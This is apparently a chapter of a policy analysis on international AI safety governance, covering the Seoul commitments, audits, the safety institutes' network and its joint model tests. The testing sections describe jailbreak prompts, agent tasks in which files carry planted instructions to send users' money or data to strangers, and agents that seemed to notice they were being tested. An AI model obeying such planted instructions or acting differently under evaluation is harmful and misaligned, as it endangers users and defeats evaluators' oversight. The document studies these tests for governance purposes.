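The companies also promised to follow current good practice, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and publicly reporting what the models can and cannot do.

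Item IV is the strongest promise from either summit, because a company that keeps it may have to give up a product. Its weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A company that involves no outsiders can comply with item VIII by stating that it doesn't. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, as long as they publicly explained why.

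The Commitments do not mention human rights, although the Hiroshima code had said seven months earlier that developers should act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Only item II involves international law. Under it, for example, a company whose home government has joined the biological weapons convention should set its thresholds accordingly, but the company has to work out for itself what that means.

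Even supporters expected legislation to follow. In the British press release, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that when the magazine asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, given its institute's trouble getting access to models, the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

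### Whether the companies kept their word

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories shortly after the deadline, which it put at 10 February 2025. It reported in a press release that ten of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

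The number of signatories with frameworks has grown to 12 of 20, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Ten of these are among the original 16 signatories and two are among the four that joined later. METR lists six signatories that have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its own devices. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the summit, so the summit did not prompt all twelve.

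Stelling and colleagues, of the research group SaferAI, examined what the twelve documents commit companies to. They drew up 65 criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it ignores and 100% on one it meets to the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, two others reviewed it, and the group published its reasons for all 780 scores.

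Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These figures look worse than they are, because the standard came from industries that have managed lethal risks for decades, and the researchers call it aspirational. It is fairer to compare each company with what its rivals already do. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had published on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the immaturity of the field can't be the only reason for the low scores.

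The gaps were largest in governance, where companies could most easily adopt established practices. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most did not mention an executive in charge of risk. None committed to a process for identifying kinds of risk it had not already listed.

The study covers only documents, so how much and how well a company writes can make it score higher or lower than its actual care warrants. It also checks whether a process exists, not whether it works. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

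They also report a case in which a company removed thresholds it had set for itself. xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them, and in August it issued a final framework without them.

A broader assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), followed in July 2026. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and one indicator is support for a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so the overall grades cover much more than the Seoul promises. The panel's separate grade for safety frameworks is more relevant, and the table shows it alongside the 2025 scores for every signatory that either group assessed.

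| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not assessed |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not assessed |
| Amazon | 18% | Not assessed |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not assessed |
| Magic | 11% | Not assessed |
| Naver | 10% | Not assessed |
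| Cohere | 8% | Not assessed |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | No framework | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | F |

The two groups used different methods and still agree on who leads. They would probably also agree that leading is not saying much.

The institute's most serious finding, on item IV, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Anthropic's framework has changed especially fast. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later.

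The companies argue that if one careful developer stops and the others don't, the world will get the dangerous model anyway, from someone less careful. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore endorsed the option of a joint pause, on verifiable terms, by several well-resourced companies in the United States, China and other countries. The Commitments allow a company to revise its approach, but item IV has no exception for competition, and 16 companies signed it together partly to lessen the worry that others wouldn't stop. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, which falls short of the promise to give reasons.

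*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. The top six all reached at least 66%, and all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. These scores seem better than those for the Seoul commitments, but the two sets rest on different criteria, so they do not show that companies took the earlier commitments more seriously.

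### The complaint against Google DeepMind

The best-known accusation of a breach concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made an experimental version free to everyone on 25 March 2025, according to the timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Google published no details of safety testing at the time. A six-page model card, a document describing a model and its tests, followed about three weeks later.

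On 29 August 2025, PauseAI released a letter in which a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights in the House of Lords. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians. Browne warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated the commitments as optional. TIME reported the letter first, and Nolan (2025) covered it for Fortune in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

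Google DeepMind denied that it had broken its promise and said that a more detailed technical report would follow, according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*, a summary of Fortune's coverage. The wording of the commitments gave it a case. The companies promised to report publicly on what their models can do but set no deadline, so a late report may still count. This is a poor way to keep a safety promise, since people were using the model for weeks before they could read anything about its risks.

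The parliamentarians had a stronger case about outside testers. Item VIII obliges a company to explain what part outsiders play, and Kidron argued that people need to know who tested a model and when. TIME had reported that the British institute did not receive this model before Google deployed it. But the Commitments name no one to decide such a dispute, so the parliamentarians could only try to embarrass the company.

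### Laws, auditors and the White House accord

Legislators have since given the frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and a company that violates its own risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice and supplying a framework to the AI Office. Mistral has signed the code, so it may have to supply a framework, though it has not published one. The Future of Life Institute notes that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as these legal deadlines approached.

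Punishing companies for breaking their own rules, as the Californian approach does, gives their lawyers a reason to keep the rules vague. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

Vague rules also make outside audits difficult. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes three methods. Reviewers can grade a company's promises as written, turn them into specific controls and check those, or rate how mature the company's processes are. Grading the promises leaves the most to interpretation. Auditors in finance commonly check controls, but someone must first turn a phrase like "may consider pausing" into a control that can be checked.

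In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed with President Trump to accept audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that also covers internal controls and board oversight. All six companies had already signed the Seoul Commitments, directly or through a subsidiary.

The accord at first had no timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that the companies and the administration's AI task force settled on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee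 meet to review compliance.

The accord goes further than Seoul on outside scrutiny, since companies there only had to explain whether outsiders were involved. However, the companies will choose the auditors, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord's membership is also much narrower, with no company from China, Europe, South Korea or the Gulf and no government except that of the United States. None of the five deadlines concerns human rights or international law. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, which no government in Seoul had promised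 to do with the Commitments.

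## The San Francisco meeting of November 2024

The safety institutes first met as a group on 20 and 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul summit and two weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the meeting, a working session for technical experts officially called the "inaugural convening" of the Network. When the United States announced it that September, press reports such as AFP's *US to host global AI safety summit in San Francisco* (2024) called it a "global AI safety summit", but it was not part of the main series of summits, which went on from Seoul to Paris. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, called it the "first get-down-to-work meeting" after the two summits, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*.

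The experts discussed AI-generated content, tests of foundation models (general-purpose models on which companies build other products) and risk assessments. The official fact sheet, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, also lists AI developers, academics, civil society leaders and scientists from governments outside the Network among the participants. Before the meeting, the members had already agreed on a mission statement and a joint statement on risk, finished a pilot test of one of Meta's models and collected pledges of research money, so the two days were mainly for working out what to do next. None of the documents creates a legal duty.

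### The mission statement and the joint statement on risk

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued its mission statement in the name of the institutes and offices themselves, not of their governments. This makes it a weaker instrument than the Seoul Declaration, which leaders adopted. Agency heads set out how they hoped to work together, "in line with our mandates", and they could not commit their ministers to anything. They chose four areas:

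- Research: study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI together with outside scientists, and share the most relevant results.
- Testing: work towards common best practices, possibly through joint tests and by sharing the results of national ones.
- Guidance: develop shared approaches to matters such as how to interpret a test.
- Inclusion: share information and technical tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

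Each of the four priorities in the mission statement begins with "we plan" and contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Before the meeting, CSIS had urged the members to set priorities, deliverables and timelines, and suggested that they list the specific risks they would test for. The statement sets priorities but includes no timelines or list of risks. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that members would have to demonstrate progress on testing by the Paris summit, but the mission statement does not require this.

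The Network also had very little structure. The United States became its first chair, and the members left the questions of how it would be governed and how often it would meet for discussion in San Francisco. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, thought it was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right. They proposed a small secretariat, working groups and joint funding.

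The joint statement on risk has more substance. The EU AI Office coordinated the text with Britain, according to the European Commission. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), the members agreed that a risk assessment should have six qualities:

- Actionable: its results lead directly to proportionate safeguards, for example because the assessor compares them with a level of risk fixed in advance.
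- Transparent: the assessor discloses methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial secrets allow.
- Comprehensive: it uses several methods and covers existing as well as potential harms, including the effects of many people using products built on the model.
- Multistakeholder: engineers work with social scientists and other specialists, and hear from companies, civil society and people whom the system may directly affect.
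- Iterative: the assessor repeats it at regular intervals, before release and afterwards.
- Reproducible: an outsider can follow the documentation and check the result.

Suppose the asylum agency's scoring software ran on a general-purpose model. An assessor who took these qualities seriously would examine harm from products built on that model, consult the people they affect and document the work well enough for someone else to repeat it. Such an assessment could well reveal the dialect error. It would be more useful to the applicant than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but nobody has to carry it out, and the members kept their "flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt" their own assessments.

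The statement also does not settle how much risk is too much, a question the ministers had left open in Seoul. The members wrote that an assessor "can" define a tolerance in advance, but they did not propose one. Adan and colleagues had advised this restraint, arguing that the acceptable level of risk is more a normative decision than an empirical one and is best left outside the Network. That is sensible, but in November 2024 no other international body was setting a level, and the companies were continuing to choose their own.

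### Synthetic content and the $11 million

Synthetic content is text, sound, images or video that software has generated or significantly altered. The members were most concerned about sexual images of children, sexual images of adults made without their consent, fraud and impersonation. Led by Australia and Canada, they outlined a joint research agenda before the meeting, gathered comments on it in San Francisco and published it the following July as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025).

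The agenda has four parts. Researchers should find out how well the safeguards inside models work, and whether those safeguards still work after a user retrains the model for a special purpose. They should test existing ways of showing where content came from, such as watermarks (signals embedded in the content) and records of its origin. They should study how synthetic content spreads and how it affects public trust. They should also develop better techniques, because no single technique gives reliable protection yet. Text watermarks, for instance, disappear when someone translates the text. Detection software is more likely to wrongly flag an English essay as machine-written if the author learned English as a second language, which is the same kind of error as in the asylum example.

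Nine of the ten members supported the published agenda. The United States is not listed as a supporter, although its own institute had called for research on the same subject a month before the meeting, in NIST's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content*. The agenda does not bind its supporters.

The hosts announced "more than $11 million" for this research. The total depends on how one counts South Korea's contribution:

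| Source | Full pledge | Counted for one year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million | $3.8 million |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million | $3 million |
| South Korea | $7.2 million over four years | $1.8 million |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year | $1.42 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25 million | $0.25 million |
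| Total | $16.67 million, with one year of Australia's | $11.27 million |

The official figure therefore fits only if Korea's pledge counts for a single year. The hosts could have announced more than $16 million by counting the whole pledge. However, they counted all of USAID's $3.8 million, the largest item, although it was for "safe and responsible AI" in the countries where the agency worked and research on synthetic content was only one of its purposes. Without the American share, the one-year total is $7.47 million. For comparison, CSIS put the annual budget of a typical institute in the Network at around $10 million, and Britain's at about $65 million.

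The American money was also the first to come into doubt. The Trump administration dismantled USAID early in 2025, and on 10 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that it was cancelling 83 percent of the agency's programmes. Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025) reported that the cuts had ended several AI projects, including a scheme with the Mozilla Foundation to teach responsible computing in Kenya, South Africa and other countries. A State Department spokesperson said critical programmes remained active but did not say whether any involved AI. The department later told Congress it planned to dissolve USAID and absorb some of its functions, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *America adrift*.

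There appears to be no public account of what happened to the $3.8 million. USAID had designated it for a fiscal year that was less than half over when Rubio made his announcement, so most of it probably never reached researchers. But the agency may have spent part of the money before the cuts or passed it to the State Department.

Leading developers and philanthropists finance the AI Safety Fund, which invited proposals on synthetic content. In 2025 it gave more than $5 million to 11 projects across that subject and three others, but none of the project titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions synthetic content. Most of the titles concern AI agents, biological threats or cybersecurity.

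### Why the statements leave out rights and law

Neither the mission statement nor the joint statement on risk mentions human rights or international law. The closest phrase in the joint statement is "international and domestic frameworks", which the members used, as with "applicable legal frameworks" at Bletchley, to keep their freedom to differ from one another. The research agenda mentions human rights only in passing, in connection with civil society groups such as WITNESS, which had studied how labels on the origin of content might harm people's rights.

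The omission may reflect a sensible division of labour. The institutes described themselves as "technical organisations", and experts can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen without needing a treaty. CSIS argued that many other AI initiatives relied on diplomats without technical expertise, and that the Network should supply that expertise instead of duplicating their work. Several of those initiatives dealt with rights, including the resolution the General Assembly adopted in March and the Council of Europe Convention, which the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in September.

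But rights may also have dropped out of cooperation between allies as that cooperation became practical. The members in San Francisco built on the Seoul Statement of Intent, which had left rights out, and their own document did the same. The American hosts had a particular reason to include them, because four weeks earlier, in NSM-25, President Biden had told his officials to work with allies on rules for AI that follow international law and protect human rights.

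The members did not keep to technical matters, which weakens the case for a division of labour. They wrote about "human wellbeing, peace, and prosperity", about cultural and linguistic diversity, and about sharing the benefits of AI with countries at all stages of development. The joint statement also refers to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and other problems. A clause on human rights would have fitted alongside these. Choosing what to measure is not purely technical either. An institute with time for only a few tests has to decide whether to test for discrimination, and a reference to states' existing obligations would have been a reason to do so.

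There is no sign that any member wanted to keep human rights out, and some of the work protected them in substance. It addressed sexual images made without consent, which seriously invade privacy. The pilot test covered several languages, which addressed a problem close to the asylum applicant's. A technical body can do this kind of work without citing a treaty.

The members failed to write down the division of labour. They could have named the organisations responsible for rights, as the leaders in Seoul had named the Council of Europe, and committed to sending them relevant findings. As a result, an evaluator who found that a model served some groups of people badly had no instruction from the Network to tell anyone who could act on it.

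### Who belonged, and why China did not

The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the parties to the Seoul Statement of Intent, except that Kenya joined as the only African member, and Germany and Italy took part only through the European Union. No member came from Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. CSIS observed that neither Kenya nor Australia had clearly said whether it would set up an institute.

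China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and taken part in talks in Seoul, but it did not belong to the Network. Raimondo gave slightly different impressions of why. In the September announcement she spoke of coordination with "allies and like-minded partners". In an interview at the time she said that every country ought to be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in nuclear weapons or bioterrorism, and that officials were still working out which other scientists might attend. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was blunter in a recorded message to the meeting, warning, according to TIME, that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road".

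The main argument for a like-minded group is that its members can trust each other with sensitive information. Test results can show how to use a model for a cyberattack, and the methods testers use to bring out a model's hidden abilities could help a rival build a stronger one. Adan and colleagues added that companies might refuse voluntary tests if they knew the results would be shared widely. A small group also decides faster. CSIS feared that members without enough expertise would make cooperation harder and less effective, even if they shared the founders' values, and it suggested a minimum level of capacity for new members.

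However, a dangerous model can do harm across borders, and some of the most capable developers are Chinese. On the day the meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that, according to TIME, was thought to be the first to rival OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning. Safety practices that exclude such companies leave a large gap. They may also be harder to spread later, because governments are less likely to adopt rules they had no part in writing.

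Secrecy was a weak reason to exclude China from the work discussed in San Francisco. The members published their statements, and the pilot test used Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone could download. Chinese scientists could have joined in without learning anything sensitive. Secrecy would matter if the members went on to exchange the results of national security tests, but Adan and colleagues thought that such exchanges might have to be limited to countries that already shared intelligence. That would exclude some of the Network's own members, so a closed membership would not be enough to keep those results secret.

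Their solution was tiered membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes, countries with newer programmes would be associates, and companies, universities and international organisations could be observers. Individual Chinese researchers, university centres or technical organisations might then join as associates or observers, without the US government having to accept the Chinese government as an equal partner. This seems the best of the proposals at the time, though it would have been hard to persuade Washington to accept it. The day before the meeting, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to build AI that outperforms people at every mental task.

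The documents do not support another possible argument for a like-minded group, that democracies can agree on more ambitious language about rights. The declaration that 28 countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, agreed to at Bletchley mentions human rights three times. The mission statement of the Network, a much smaller group consisting mostly of democracies, does not mention them.

### TRAINS and the change of government

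On the first day of the meeting, the US institute announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. It was an American body, not a project of the Network. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the institute chaired it, and the first members came from four departments:

- Defense, including the National Security Agency
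- Energy, with ten of its national laboratories
- Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- Health and Human Services, through the National Institutes of Health

The taskforce's members would develop new tests, assess national security risks together and attack models to find their weaknesses. Their work would include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The arrangement implemented the approach to testing in NSM-25. The United States thus kept its most sensitive testing at home while it discussed common methods with its partners. The announcement mentions American leadership and misuse by adversaries but not international humanitarian law, even though the taskforce would look at military capabilities.

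The Biden administration, which hosted the meeting, had two months left in office. Trump had promised to undo Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had led to the creation of the US institute, and Congress had not established the institute in law. TIME wrote that it was unclear how Trump's victory would affect the institute and American AI policy. Jackson thought it especially important for the United States to clarify its position at the meeting, since support for AI safety in the country was not overwhelming. She pointed to Trump's promise and to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who attended the meeting and had vetoed a bill on powerful AI models that September.

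Some of the advocates were already presenting safety in terms that a different government might accept. In a Microsoft-funded paper written before the election, CSIS recommended replacing "doom and gloom" with a message about trust and the adoption of AI. It also argued that the Network would give Washington a say in European safety rules that would apply mainly to American companies. Raimondo similarly told the delegates in her speech that safety "is good for innovation" because it builds trust, although she also warned against letting ambition "allow us to sleepwalk into our own undoing".

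Others thought persuasion was not enough. Raimondo had said in September that the United States probably needed to move beyond a voluntary system and that Congress had to act. At the meeting, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supported mandatory testing of advanced models but cautioned that governments would have to be "really careful" about how they did it.

The national security work fared better under Trump. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the institute but re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name. The TRAINS taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. NIST reported that month that evaluators from across the government could take part in CAISI's tests of companies' models and regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. The agreements with the companies also allow tests in classified settings.

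The institute was in a poor state by November 2026, when ABC News published an Associated Press investigation, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had no permanent director, and its annual allocation of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could lead to findings being softened to suit the industry, while others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, so the public has little means of judging who is right.

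## The Network since San Francisco: joint tests and a new name

The institutes that met in San Francisco had agreed to work towards common ways of testing AI models, and members of the Network ran three joint testing exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. All three focused more on how to test than on whether a particular model was safe.

### Three institutes and one maths test

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes three of them. GSM8K contains school maths word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, and some of its questions have no answer in the passage, so a model that makes one up loses marks. MMMLU tests knowledge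 in fourteen languages. The teams knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 had probably become too easy to show differences between good models, but used them to see whether three teams testing the same model would get the same result.

On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Yet the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 96.4% in the American test and 94.8% in the British one.

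The teams exchanged code, read through the model's answers together and traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on the length of an answer, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A tight limit can cut the model off before it reaches the final number. The other was parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text. A parser can miss a correct number that appears in an unexpected place. Once the teams had aligned their settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

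Singapore's error rate had fallen from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of the mistakes it first recorded came from the test. Nobody's safety depended on these sums, but if the benchmark had measured a dangerous skill and governments had agreed on extra safeguards for any model scoring above 92%, the same model would have needed them in Washington and London but, with its original score, not in Singapore.

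On the reading test, the teams deliberately instructed the model in different ways. The Americans had it reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, and it scored 82.7. Singapore and Britain both gave basic instructions. The model scored 77.5 for Singapore, which added four examples, and 73.3 for Britain, which added none. All three scores are valid, but the American score is closer to what the model can do for a user who puts in effort, which a government would want to know about a skill that criminals might use.

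Only the US institute ran the language benchmark. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the institute had supplied all the examples of reasoning in English, which may have widened the gap. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, and the Network presented it in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports its main part in full. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models whose weights anyone can download, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

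They started with 699 English prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, meant to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another 148 were about privacy, and 100 each were about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to check that the models didn't refuse everything. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translated prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. Singapore then ran the prompts on both models. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language marked it again. Where the two marks differed, the human one was used.

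On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results were generally slightly better in English, and those in every other language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. The gaps were larger in some categories. On jailbreaking, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. On privacy, results were worse in English than in other languages, about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other.

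The AI judge was least reliable in some of the languages where outside checks would be most useful. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Its most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man would work for a DNA test. The model explained what the test needed and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

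Translation also caused problems. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, and found that some prompts no longer tested anything. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, led by Britain. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, ten times each. Japan and South Korea translated material to see whether the model's skills changed with the language. The Network's summary contains no scores for this part. According to the summary, the members agreed on their prompts and software beforehand, so they did not have to search for differences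 as they had with the maths test.

### What this means for equal protection

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists language among the grounds on which states may not discriminate. A company does not violate it by selling a model with weaker safeguards in Korean, but a public agency whose AI service gives worse or more harmful answers in one language than in others may have to fix the problem or justify it. If the country's own institute helped to run these tests, the agency would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the difference.

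Weak safeguards in one language can endanger people who don't speak it. Safeguards against jailbreaking mostly protect third parties from the user, and a criminal whose request is refused in English can have it translated into Kiswahili. A model's weakest language therefore limits how well it protects everyone. The models also served speakers of Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili worse, producing more invented or meaningless text in those languages than in widely used ones. A developer that relies on an AI judge is less likely to notice this.

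These figures come from one run per language, with few human markers and two models that were not at the frontier even then. They are enough to show that a test in English does not establish how safe a model is in other languages, but not to rank the languages. They are also of little use to buyers, because the institutes named the two models without disclosing which results belonged to which. A Kenyan ministry could learn that one model was far safer than the other in Kiswahili, but not which one.

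### Agents that leak, steal and hack

The third exercise, published for the Network's Vancouver meeting in July 2025, was the largest and tested models working as agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands.

Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, while Cantonese and Malay dropped out. The agents worked with simulated tools, so no real money moved. The tasks were of three kinds:

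- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or website that the agent reads contains a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The agent should do the job and ignore the instruction.
- The user makes a harmless request with a hidden risk, for instance to post a set of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent should leave out the password or ask first.

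The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Even the highest pass rates were below those for the weakest category in the second exercise, although the models and tasks were different. The pass rates understate how safe the agents were, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using its tools badly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. The pass rate therefore reflects competence as well as safety, and the researchers found it hard to predict how safely the agents would behave once they became more capable.

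There was no consistent pattern between languages. The larger model did better in English, but the smaller one didn't, and there were so few tasks that a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three of them.

AI judges did worse here than with conversations. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* puts average disagreement with human markers at about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. In one task, the user asked to have money moved from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. A few agents also seemed to realise they were being tested. One filled in a social security application for an invented person while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly. If agents behave differently when they suspect a test, the results may not carry over to real work.

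Britain led the cybersecurity strand. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two more unnamed models on 119 tasks from two hacking benchmarks, with ten attempts at each, and varied one setting at a time. Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and doubling the number of tokens produced almost no extra successes. In the maths test, by contrast, an unsuitable limit had helped to distort the score. Small differences in method can matter a great deal, but testers can't tell which ones do without trying them.

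Repeated attempts mattered more. On about half of the tasks in the easier benchmark, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so one attempt would have been a poor guide to what it could do. Faults in the testing environment also turned up in 13 to 40% of the failed tasks. The institutes' reports differ on which model got worse at higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Seah and colleagues found the decline in "Model E", whereas the British summary attributes it to "Model F".

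### The missing American name

The United States was one of three testers in the first exercise. Vij and colleagues list nine participants in the second, and Seah and colleagues list nine in the third. The United States is the only founding member missing from both lists. Neither report gives a reason.

The United States still had some part in the second and third exercises. The Network's Paris summary credits it with input and analysis in the cybersecurity part of the second, a part that Vij and colleagues do not cover. In the third, the institutes ran one of the hacking benchmarks with software that the US centre had written, as Seah and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

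The change of government most likely explains the US absence from the second exercise. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris meeting, and Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that his administration had cancelled trips by the institute's representatives. The Commerce Department did not immediately comment. The third exercise overlapped with the reorganisation of the US institute that spring and summer, which may have left its staff with little time or authority to take part. The United States had returned by July, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) lists it among those represented in Vancouver. Kenya is the founding member missing from that list.

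### Three new names

Britain renamed its institute first, on 14 February 2025, two days after the Paris meeting ended. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, turned the AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted that its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start. That fairly describes most of its tests, but bias had been part of the institute's original task, and the government was now publicly giving it up. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected instead to the announced partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, which it took as a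 sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of frontier AI.

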